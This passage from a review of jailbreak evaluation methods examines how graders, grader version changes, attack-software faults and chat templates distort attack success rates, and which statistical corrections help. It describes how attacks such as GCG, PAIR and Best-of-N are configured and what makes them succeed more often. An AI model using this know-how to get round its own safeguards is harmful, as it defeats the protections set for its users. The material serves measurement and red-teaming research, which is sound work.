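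No grader was the strictest on every attack. The classifier from Huang and colleagues' study gave the translation attack a success rate of 62.7%, far higher than the rubric did, but it gave the story-based DeepInception attack 0%, compared with 37.3% under the rubric. Part of the difference may come from the graders' different rules for choosing among several responses to a request.

These results are compatible with the stable ranking in Wan and colleagues' study. The two attacks in that study scored very far apart, whereas Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks that produced different kinds of text. A ranking is most likely to change when one attack produces a type of response, such as a translation or a story, that a particular grader judges poorly.

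### Different definitions and plain errors

Two graders may disagree because they define harm differently or because one of them has made a mistake. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's service flagged it for violence, while HarmBench's classifier and one of the GPT-4o graders treated it as parody. Either verdict is defensible, depending on whether the aim is to find violent text or convincing misinformation. But a grader that counts a refusal as a successful attack has made a mistake under any sensible definition.

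A verdict may also be wrong because the researcher chose an unsuitable tool. OpenAI's service missed 35 of the 48 successes, and 23 of those misses were responses to requests for misinformation, which the service was never meant to detect. The researcher has to choose a grader that covers misinformation or remove those requests from the test, because more careful grading can't fix the problem.

Labelling each response on several questions would help to separate the two causes. If annotators record whether the model refused, whether it did what the attacker asked and whether the output could cause harm, researchers can compare each grader's verdicts with the labels for the question it is meant to answer. Any remaining mismatch is then an error by the grader or the annotator. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) do part of this in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* by scoring responses for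 "legitimization" and "enablement", roughly whether they make a harm seem acceptable and whether they help someone to cause it.

Even a detailed standard doesn't prevent errors. Maple and colleagues found that their language-model graders tended to mark safe responses as unsafe, and they left one of their 12 attacks out of the results because of a grader problem. Three of the eight models they tested gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. The team lists the graders' behaviour as a possible explanation, along with the models' real robustness and their tendency to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak.

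### Six graders compared with human labels

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six graders from jailbreak research on two sets of human-labelled responses. Five of them need a general language model, and Mu used the same version of Qwen for all five, so differences among them come from their methods and prompts rather than the underlying model. The sixth, HarmBench's classifier, is itself a model.

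JADES was the most accurate on both sets. It splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions, scores the response on each and combines the scores.

| Grader | Accuracy, 400 responses including refusals | Accuracy, 330 responses without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92.3% | 95.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 89.5% | 93.0% |

HarmBench's classifier came next, with 88.3% on the first set. JailbreakBench's grader, which uses a single overall verdict, did noticeably worse on both sets. Its accuracy on the second set was 85.5%, where a grader that marked nothing as a success would have scored 78%. Only 64.7% of the responses JailbreakBench's grader marked as successes there were real ones. Mu's figures imply that it marked 85 responses as successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 of the 73 real successes. The resulting ASR of about 26% is fairly close to the true 22% because the two kinds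 of error partly cancelled out.

The creators of JADES compiled the first set, and the creators of JailMeter, another grader, compiled the second. A grader might do well on its creators' own data because both reflect the same idea of success. JADES also came first on JailMeter's data, which makes its lead more convincing. However, its advantage over StrongREJECT on the first set is 11 responses out of 400, and Mu ran the shared model at temperature 1.0, so another run could change the gap. The finding that structured grading beats a single overall verdict has better support than the exact ranking of the top graders.

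Erez and colleagues ran the opposite test, changing the grader model while keeping the grading method the same. Across the 22 Garak categories, agreement with GPT-5.2 was 82.0% for Phi-4, 85.3% for GPT-4o and 89.3% for Grok 4.1. A paper therefore needs to name both the grading method and the grader model.

Graders can also be combined. A majority vote of those three models reached 88.1%, slightly below Grok alone, because the weaker models sometimes outvoted it. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes a stricter rule, which counts an attempt only if at least four of five models from different companies find the response harmful. This panel judges only the possible successes picked out by a fast grader, which also guides the attack. The panel removes many false successes but can't recover successes that the first grader missed, so it can only lower the ASR.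 The result isn't directly comparable with an ASR from a single grader.

### Graders that change without notice

The best-known case of a hosted grader that changed between studies is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores how toxic a text is. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) rescored about 99,000 prompts from a popular test set that its makers had scored by 2020. In the new scores, from February 2023, the number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way. Random variation would have produced many changes in both directions, so the service had become more lenient.

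Changes to Perspective also affected a public ranking. HELM, a Stanford benchmark, listed toxicity results for 37 language models and added new models over time, so older entries had scores from older versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the stored responses, 13 models got a different result on the main measure and 24 changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place (first is least toxic). Cohere's models stayed near the top.

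Jigsaw announced some updates but said it couldn't announce all of them, and users couldn't choose an earlier version. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close after December 31, 2026. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 61 papers that had used it to evaluate language models, including in red teaming. After the closure, nobody will be able to check those scores by running the same grader again. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so researchers can at least compare a new grader with the old one on those texts.

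Other hosted graders carry the same risk. OpenAI plans to continuously upgrade the model behind its moderation service and warns that rules based on its scores may need recalibration. Wan and colleagues used the default version in May 2026, so anyone who repeats their study may get different verdicts on identical responses.

Even an announced grader upgrade can change scores substantially. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) replaced language-model graders with the next version from the same family. The graders scored research proposals, so the effects may differ in size for red teaming. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, and switching to it from version 3.1 replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Version 3.2 still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone who read only the comments wouldn't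 have noticed the failure.

Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change, which need different remedies. If all scores shift but their order stays the same, a new cutoff is enough. If the order changes, the team has to grade the old responses again. If nearly all scores become identical, the new grader is unusable for that task. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 gradings of a fixed set of items are enough to tell which change has occurred.

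Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a similar check for benchmarks that keep adding models: the organisers grade a fixed set of texts again each time they add a model. Since the texts never change, a shift in their scores beyond the grader's normal variation must come from the grader. *Who Drifted* (2026) tests statistical methods for telling a change in the grader from a change in the system under evaluation. In one test, the researchers kept the same grading model but told it to be stricter. A red team that grades only new responses could easily mistake the stricter grading for a less safe model.

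## How grader errors distort success rates, and how to correct them

If a team uses one fixed version of a grader for every target, the grader can't change partway through a comparison. The comparison can still be wrong, because the grader may make more mistakes on one target's responses than on another's.

### From the true rate to the reported rate

Let $a$ be the true success rate, the share of responses that really meet the team's criterion for success. A grader's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it marks as successes. Real successes make up a share $a$ of all responses, and the grader marks a fraction TPR of them. Failures make up the other $1-a$, and the grader marks a fraction FPR of those. The expected ASR is the sum:

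$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\times a+\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally safe targets can appear to differ. In their example, each target has a true success rate of 0.5, and the grader is 80% accurate on both.

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.80 |
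| Expected ASR | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

The grader causes the entire 14-point gap, and readers could not detect it from a paper that reported only the grader's accuracy.

Missed successes lower the measured ASR and false positives raise it. These errors cancel only when the true rate $a$ equals $\mathrm{FPR}/(\mathrm{FPR}+1-\mathrm{TPR})$. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a grader overstates true rates below this point and understates those above it. The point is 0.40 for target A and 0.75 for target B, so a true rate of 0.5 would be understated for A and overstated for B. False positives matter most for well-defended models, whose true rates are low. With target B's error rates, a model that never misbehaved would have a measured ASR of 30%.

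If the grader's TPR and FPR were the same on both targets, the expected ASRs would be in the right order, but the gap between them would be too small, because it equals the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. With a TPR − FPR of 0.6, a developer that cut its true rate by ten points would measure a drop of six points.

In practice, a grader's error rates vary with the model being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Wan and colleagues' counts for OpenAI's moderation service imply an FPR of about 2% on Llama 2 and 7% on Llama 3, which accounts for the misleading gap between the two models. Error rates can also depend on the attack. Attacks that add nonsense text to a request may produce garbled or invented answers, which some graders count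 as successes.

False positives accumulate over repeated tries just as real successes do. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of failed responses as successes and its errors are independent, an attack that never works would appear to succeed on about 39% of requests with 50 tries each. In practice, errors probably cluster on certain requests, which would lower this figure. Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, including how it selects among responses, because a grader that does well on single responses may do badly on the most suspicious response out of several hundred.

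### Recovering the true rate

Solving the formula for $a$ gives

$$\hat a=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For target A it gives $(0.46-0.16)/0.60=0.5$, and for target B $(0.60-0.30)/0.60=0.5$.

The correction works only if the error rates are right for each target. If a team measured them on target A and reused them for target B, the corrected rate for B would be $(0.60-0.16)/0.60$, or 0.73, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to 23.

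The estimator is also unstable when TPR and FPR are close, because it divides by their difference. If a grader marks 55% of real successes and 45% of real failures as successes, a one-point error in the measured ASR becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

The team also has to estimate TPR and FPR, usually by having people label some of the responses. Suppose it grades $n$ responses automatically, and people label $m_1$ real successes and $m_0$ real failures. The variance that Lee and colleagues give for the corrected rate is then

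$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat a)\approx\frac{\dfrac{\mathrm{ASR}(1-\mathrm{ASR})}{n}+a^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1}+(1-a)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0}}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2}.$$

For target A, with 1,000 graded responses and 50 labels of each kind, the standard error is about 7 points. Counting successes among 100 randomly chosen human labels, without using the grader, would have given a standard error of 5 points. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a grader that is equally accurate on successes and failures has to be right at least 85% of the time before correcting its verdicts beats counting the human labels. That threshold applies at a true rate of 50%, which is the best case, and rises to about 96% at a true rate of 5%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots' answers, was accurate enough, though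 GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

Small samples of labels are especially risky when success rates are low. Suppose the measured ASR is 5%, the TPR is 90%, and the grader wrongly marks three of 100 human-labelled failures as successes. The corrected rate is 2.3%. But three errors in 100 are compatible with an FPR from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the true rate could be almost 5% or practically zero. Labelling more failures would help most here, and Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels suggests about ten failures for every success.

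Two cases from outside red teaming show how the correction can fail. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three negative-class labels for one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated grader flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the reported rate is zero, the formula can't give a result above zero, so it can't correct a perfect safety score upwards.

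### An audit with 6,642 human labels

For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected far more human labels than most validations of red-teaming graders. They used 100 HarmBench requests to attack four open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The five attacks were direct requests with repeated sampling, GCG, a version of GCG that learns from a grader's scores, Best-of-N and PAIR. People rated responses from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful. Incorrect instructions could count as harmful if the model was clearly trying to comply.

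The team then compared four graders with the human labels: HarmBench's classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. It used 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The graders' average accuracy was only slightly higher (the paper gives both 53% and 57%). On direct requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. A different cutoff would not have made JailJudge reliable, because on responses from Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that it scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

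These results are limited because people labelled only responses that another grader, a small model trained for StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The team did this to save money, since most attempts end in an obvious refusal. But obvious refusals are also the easiest responses to grade, so leaving them out lowers a grader's measured accuracy. Suppose a grader correctly rejects 900 plain refusals and is right on 55 of 100 flagged responses. Its accuracy is 55% on the flagged responses but 95.5% on all 1,000. The sample also excludes every real success that the StrongREJECT grader missed, so it can't be used to estimate how many successes a normal test overlooks.

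The human raters judged 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper reports this as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, apparently with the percentages swapped. About 22% were harmful, so nearly four in five of the StrongREJECT grader's positive verdicts were wrong. Even a fairly accurate grader can be wrong this often when real successes are rare. A grader with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1.6% would have the same share of wrong positives if only one response in 200 were a real success, which is plausible for Best-of-N with up to 10,000 tries per request.

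But refusals don't explain all of the difference from other studies. In Mu's comparison, the best grader reached 95% accuracy on a set that contained no refusals. Schwinn and colleagues' responses were probably harder to grade because they had already misled one grader or come close to doing so. They also used a different criterion and different target models, and all four of their graders date from 2024. The audit is strong evidence that these graders can't reliably check another grader's positive verdicts, but much weaker evidence that an ordinary ASR is no better than a coin toss.

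The audit also shows how false positives can reverse a ranking. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks, but it dropped to last place when the team multiplied each ASR by the grader's precision (the share of its positive verdicts that were right). This correction removes the false positives but doesn't restore the missed successes, so the error formula reduces to $\mathrm{TPR}\times a$. For targets A and B it would give 0.38 and 0.45, although the true rate for both is 0.5.

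The correction also treats each request as having one flagged response. If each flagged response has a 20% chance of being a real success, ten independent ones have an 89% chance of including at least one. The reversal therefore applies to tests that stop at the first positive verdict, as many do. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per request, though this helps less if the grader keeps making the same mistake on the same request.

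### Panels of graders

Taking a vote among several graders may not correct their individual errors. Schwinn and colleagues compared four graders on each of 100 behaviours and found that agreement between them did not reliably mean they were correct. On several behaviours, the graders were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Averaging their scores didn't produce a clear correlation with the human ratings either.

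Votes add less information when graders make the same mistakes. If $k$ graders' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, their votes are worth about

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine language models on a task unrelated to red teaming, which makes the panel worth 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be worth fewer than 2.6 votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a less correlated panel of ten was worth 3.51.

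Schwinn and colleagues collected 971 responses that at most one of their four graders judged correctly, and published them as JudgeStressTest, a set for testing new graders. To check that such responses are hard for graders in general, they selected responses that three graders had misjudged and measured the fourth grader's accuracy on them. If the errors were independent, the fourth grader would have been about as accurate as usual, but in one case its accuracy fell to 17%.

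Agreement among graders can still be informative about easy responses. The eight graders in Wan and colleagues' study were unanimous on 928 responses, nearly always to reject them, and the counts imply that at most seven of these verdicts conflicted with the human labels. A panel can therefore save people from reading hundreds of refusals, but they still need to check the disputed responses and a sample of the unanimous successes.

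### Combining a few human labels with many automatic verdicts

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the grader's performance separately for each target and attack. This requires human labels from each combination, and the labels have to include responses that the grader rejected. Let $v$ be the share of flagged responses that are real successes (the precision), and $u$ the share of unflagged ones. Then

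$$a=\mathrm{ASR}\times v+(1-\mathrm{ASR})\times u.$$

For target A, $v$ is 0.826 and $u$ is 0.222, which gives $0.38+0.12=0.50$. Schwinn and colleagues' correction uses only the first term. The full formula involves no division, so it can't produce the extreme values that the Rogan–Gladen estimator can. The second term is hard to estimate when successes are rare. If people read 100 unflagged responses and find no successes, the true share of successes among unflagged responses could still be as high as 3%, which may be more than the ASR.

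In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI (2026) labelled 600 responses, sampled to cover several models and types of harm. Their automated grader gives a positive verdict only if a response passes on three separate scores, for compliance, relevance and harmful content. It agreed with the human labels on 89% of responses, with an FPR of 2.3% and a TPR of 76.4%. These figures imply that about 96% of its positive verdicts were right, compared with 22% in Schwinn and colleagues' audit. The agreement may be slightly overstated, because the team rechecked only the labels that disagreed with the grader.

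The grader's strictness led it to miss 11.4% of real successes in cybersecurity and 33% in biology. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. If the grader always missed a third of successes in biology, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fail to qualify. The strongest attacks may well produce clearer successes that the grader misses less often, but finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is still less reassuring than finding none in cybersecurity. Only one of the four models in the main ranking, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was in the labelled sample. The other three were newer versions than those labelled.

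Reusing one set of error rates to avoid the expense of labelling every new model can produce badly wrong estimates, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The test used exam questions instead of attacks, so "success" meant a correct answer. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The grader, Mistral Large, judged Qwen's answers moderately well but was hardly better than chance on Gemma's.

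| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates was worse than not correcting. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful.

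The last method in the table belongs to a family called prediction-powered inference. It starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust for an unusual sample:

$$\hat a=\text{human rate}+\lambda\,(\text{ASR on all responses}-\text{ASR on labelled responses})$$

If people find successes in 10% of 200 labelled responses, while the grader marks 14% of the same responses and 12% of the full set as successes, the labelled sample probably has a higher success rate than the full set. Weighting the grader's two-point difference by $\lambda=0.5$ lowers the estimate from 10% to 9%. PPI++ chooses $\lambda$ to minimize the estimate's variance, so a useless grader gets a weight near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ was the only method that got the direction of the difference right, but its interval did not contain the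 true difference.

PPI++ needs labelled responses that are representative of the full set. The Rogan–Gladen estimator can use labels from a set with a different success rate, as Lee and colleagues emphasize, but only if the grader's TPR and FPR are the same in both sets. A red team can easily meet the PPI++ requirement by labelling a random sample of the responses it has already collected for each target and attack. It can't control whether the grader's error rates change on a new model, so PPI++ usually seems the safer choice.

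Fiedler recommends checking TPR − FPR for each model and the difference between models before trusting any correction. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one does not show that the correction is reliable. Targets A and B both have a TPR − FPR of exactly 0.60, yet sharing error rates between them creates an error of 23 points. Fiedler's reporting checklist also includes both error rates separately, which would reveal the problem.

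*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for when human labels are scarce. It estimates the success rate and the grader's error rates together, and restricts the error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that also groups responses by the grader's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. These reductions make the typical error up to about 5% and 16% smaller, which is useful but does not replace collecting more labels.

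Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, deal with the question a regulator might ask, whether a true rate is below a limit. Take a limit of 10% and a grader with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. A model exactly at the limit would have an expected ASR of 13.5%. The test requires the measured ASR to be far enough below this to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the error rates. With 10,000 graded responses, the requirements would be:

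| What the team knows | Highest ASR that passes | Equivalent true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact TPR and FPR | 12.9% | 9.3% |
| TPR and FPR estimated from 200 labels, 20 of them successes | 10.8% | 6.8% |
| The same 200 human labels, without the grader | – | 6.5% |

In this example, 10,000 automatic verdicts add almost nothing to 200 human labels, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. Feng and colleagues found that methods based on prediction-powered inference detected safe models more often than their own test did. They still preferred to model the error rates explicitly, because a team can then see what is wrong with its grader.

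### Easier behaviours and several graders

Another way to reduce grading errors is to drop requests whose responses graders often misjudge. Schwinn and colleagues ranked their 100 behaviours by average grader accuracy and kept the best 41 as a benchmark called ReliableBench. Graders averaged 70% accuracy on these. Part of the improvement is probably luck, because the team used the same labels to choose the behaviours and to measure the gain. Even 70% accuracy on a balanced set is low enough to distort an ASR substantially.

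The restriction also changes what the test measures. Graders tend to recognize explicit violence more easily than subtle propaganda, so a benchmark of cases that are easy to grade may leave out the harms that people also find hardest to notice. A model could improve on ReliableBench while getting worse on the other 59 behaviours. The benchmark is better suited to comparing attacks on a common set of clear cases than to deciding whether a model is safe to release.

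Reporting the ASR under several graders takes little extra work and lets readers see whether a conclusion depends on the choice of grader. But graders with shared errors can all be too high or all too low, so the true rate may lie outside the range they give, and the range is not a confidence interval. With human labels, a team can also correct each grader's ASR separately. The corrected figures should all estimate the same true rate, even if the raw ones differ widely. If the corrected figures differ by more than their standard errors allow, at least one grader's error rates don't apply to these responses, and the team needs new labels before it can trust the correction.

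## Changing the attack software and the prompt template

Even a perfect grader can only judge the responses it receives, and these depend on the program that ran the attack. Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG, an attack that adds computer-generated text to a request, on Llama 2 7B with 250 search steps and 512 candidates per step. The ASR was 4%, 18% or 34%, depending on the grader. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) used the same model and search settings and reported an ASR of 91%.

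The two teams used different requests and graders, and they also counted successes differently. Nguyen and colleagues sent only the finished prompt, once. Beyer and colleagues sent the current prompt after every step and counted a request as a success if any response succeeded, which gave each request up to 250 tries.

### Two programs with the same attack

Programs that use the same name for an attack often allow it different numbers of tries. According to Beyer and colleagues, PAIR, which uses a second language model to reword a request, can take up to 60 responses from the target. The version that Nguyen and colleagues ran took at most nine. They adapted their attacks to the computers they had and did not intend to reproduce the original papers' scores. As with repeated sampling, extra tries alone can raise the ASR.

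The stopping rule can also affect results. PAIR uses a grader during the search and stops when that grader marks a response as a success. If this grader is lenient, the search may end on a response that the final grader rejects. A program that used all its tries might have found a real success.

Programs also limit the length of a response, and a low limit can cut off an answer before it becomes harmful. Beyer and colleagues recommend letting the model finish, because a user would see the full response.

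The same program can give very different results under different settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested different configurations of PAIR and of a second attack. The best configuration of each attack failed on some requests that other configurations of the same attack could jailbreak. A developer who fixes only the weaknesses that produced the published ASR could therefore leave others open.

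### What the model reads

Suppose a harness sends the message "How long should I boil an egg?" The text that reaches the model depends on the chat template and the system prompt:

| Set-up | What the model reads, in order |
|---|---|
| Template A with its default system prompt | A start marker, a marker for the system prompt, a short instruction with today's date, a marker for the user's message, the question, an end-of-turn marker, a marker that opens the answer |
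| Template A without a system prompt | A start marker, a marker for the user's message, the question, an end-of-turn marker, a marker that opens the answer |
| Template B | The word "Question" and a colon, the question, a line break, the word "Answer" and a colon |
| No template | The question alone |

If the model's safety training used template A, the first two rows resemble its training data and the last two don't. Without a template, the model might continue with another question about eggs. The first row also changes from day to day, because some templates insert the date automatically. A team that repeats its test a month later sends slightly different prompts without having changed anything.

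The tokenizer, which splits the text into tokens, can cause further differences. GCG searches among tokens, but a hosted model accepts only text. Suppose the request ends in "sun", the attack adds "flower", and the tokenizer has a single token for "sunflower". The program may have tested "sun" and "flower" as two tokens, but the tokenizer will turn the typed word into one, so the token sequence that worked in the test cannot be sent.

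### Faults in existing attack programs

*AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich with 12 attacks, along with a companion package of 13 graders. Its developers looked for and corrected faults in existing tools. Tim Beyer is the contact author of both this paper and *Position*, so the two are not independent, but *Position* isolates some effects that the toolbox paper combines.

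The most damaging fault was a missing whitespace token. Llama 2 puts this token before the first word of every answer. GCG searches for added text that makes a chosen opening, such as "Sure, here is", as likely as possible. If the program omits the whitespace token from that opening, the search becomes much harder, because Llama 2 almost never starts an answer that way.

Beyer and colleagues tested this fault separately on 100 HarmBench requests. The ASR after 250 steps was 91% with the whitespace token in place and 63% without it. The gap is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A team with the faulty program would have concluded that Llama 2 was considerably safer than it was.

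*AdversariaLLM* reports that its corrections raise ASR by "up to 28%", also for GCG on Llama 2 7B, but doesn't specify whether this is relative or in percentage points. It is almost certainly in points, because Beyer and colleagues describe the drop from 91% to 63% as 28%, which is correct only in points. In relative terms, the correction raised the ASR by 44%. The toolbox's figure covers several tokenization fixes together, but the whitespace token alone could account for all of it.

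The "sunflower" problem was more common but had much less effect. Earlier programs checked only the added text, so they missed tokens that merged across its boundary with the request or the template. The Munich team compared its stricter filter with that of nanoGCG, a widely used version of the attack, on 750,000 candidate prompts from 3,000 runs. The strict filter rejected 56.4% of candidates and nanoGCG's rejected 54.7%. The difference affected 94% of runs, but on Llama 3.1 8B the ASR was 77% with the strict filter and 78% with nanoGCG's.

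A third fault concerned batching, which saves time by sending the model several prompts at once but requires padding when the prompts differ in length. The team compared batched responses with responses to the same prompts sent one at a time, with the model always picking the most probable token. On Llama 3.1 8B, 19% of batched responses matched for all 256 tokens with the standard software, compared with 71% with the team's own. The team said the differences were much larger than rounding would explain.

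The worst case was R2D2, a HarmBench model trained to resist attacks. With the standard software, its batched responses matched for less than half a token on average, so most differed at the first token. The correction made the match slightly worse on one of the six models, Phi-3 mini. The team didn't measure how much batching changed the ASR.

### The effect of the template

Beyer and colleagues also ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with six set-ups that a competent researcher might choose. All six used the same 100 requests, and an attack counted as successful if it worked at any step.

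| Template | Other change | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's recommended template | None | 77% |
| Hugging Face's default template | None | 85% |
| Meta's | nanoGCG's token filter | 78% |
| Meta's | Attack may use characters outside the basic English set | 73% |
| Meta's | Model stored at lower numerical precision | 71% |
| Meta's, without the system prompt | None | 47% |

Leaving out the system prompt had by far the largest effect, lowering the ASR by 30 points, which is well beyond chance. Meta recommends a system prompt for Llama 3.1 but not for Llama 2, so a harness that handles the system prompt the same way for both will be wrong for one of them.

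The smaller differences are less certain. The eight-point difference between the two templates is about 1.5 standard errors if the ASRs are treated as independent. Testing both templates on the same requests reduces the error somewhat, but GCG's search is partly random and the table gives only one result per set-up. Beyer and colleagues also write that lower precision reduced the ASR by 14 points, but that comparison also changes the template. With the same template, the drop was six points.

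In 2023, Sclar and colleagues showed that formatting changes that don't affect meaning, such as different separators or spacing, could greatly change a language model's accuracy on ordinary tasks. The effect of formatting on jailbreaks has received less attention. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ASRs with and without the chat template. Adding the template lowered the ASR on Llama 3.1 8B but raised it on Qwen3 4B, so switching templates could change which of two models looks safer. The ranking of attacks was more stable, since the incomplete prompts used in the paper's attack succeeded more often than complete ones in every case, with or without the template.

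There is little evidence on current models. These experiments used open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025. The strongest models are available only through providers that apply the template themselves, so outside researchers can vary the system prompt but not the markup around it. Larger models may well be less sensitive to formatting, but these experiments can't establish that.

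### Errors from the dataset to the grader

*Position* first appeared in March 2025 and was later presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference. It argues that small errors at every stage of a safety evaluation add up until fair comparison becomes difficult or impossible.

| Stage | Source of error | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Too few requests | With 75 successes in 150 requests, the 95% interval runs from 42% to 58% |
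| Attack | Missing whitespace token | ASR of 63% instead of 91% |
| Attack | Template, token filter, characters or precision | ASR from 71% to 85% |
| Response | Length limit and sampling | No new measurement; the paper cites earlier work such as HarmBench |
| Grading | Choice between two common graders | Gaps of up to 25 points for some attacks and 24 for some models |

For the dataset stage, Beyer and colleagues re-examined OpenAI's claim that its o1 model refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than earlier models. They estimated the scores by counting pixels in a published chart. On 313 harmful requests, o1 handled 274 correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled 247, a clear difference. On 250 harmless requests, o1 scored 232 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 222, a gap that chance could explain. The public set of harmless requests was therefore too small to support the second half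 of the claim. Beyer and colleagues still accept the whole claim because OpenAI also tested the models on larger internal datasets.

An attack can also fail when its code is correct, because of the response it aims for. Many attacks try to get an answer that begins "Sure, here", but models differ in how likely they are to begin that way. Beyer and colleagues measured this with a harmless request for a blog post about a software library. Several models with extra safety training were extremely unlikely to produce the phrase even for this request, probably because their training had included similar openings. An attack that aims for this phrase will struggle against such a model, but other attacks may still work. For example, R2D2 was trained using GCG and resists similar attacks fairly well, but PAIR still works on it.

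The grading figures come from about 5.3 million responses that both the HarmBench and StrongREJECT classifiers scored. The gap between the two graders varied widely, even among four models derived from Mistral 7B. Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces an attack or defence read about 100 responses to check that the grader still works.

The team also gives reasons for tolerating some of this noise. GCG with its default settings requires 256,000 passes through the model for each request, so requiring larger datasets would exclude many university groups. Small datasets are enough when an effect is large, and one team convincingly demonstrated a very strong attack with 50 requests. Image generation also advanced quickly even though researchers had criticised its standard metrics as biased and inconsistent with human judgement.

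This is a good argument about random error, but it doesn't cover faults like the missing whitespace token, which lowers the ASR in every run. More requests would only make the incorrect estimate more precise. The image generation example also concerns a whole field over several years, during which errors can come to light, but a buyer choosing between two models this month can't wait that long.

As a compromise, Beyer and colleagues suggest giving each dataset a small fixed subset for quick experiments and using the full set for main claims. They also want researchers to share attack code, but admit that many avoid existing toolboxes because these are inflexible, unreliable or too complicated.

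### Different scanners on the same models

A company that buys or downloads a scanner usually gets the attacks and the grader together. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, ran four scanners on the same four models. Besides Garak and PyRIT, they tested Giskard, from a company of the same name, and Meta's CyberSecEval. Each scanner used its own grader, and these were the ASRs for jailbreaks:

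| Scanner | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
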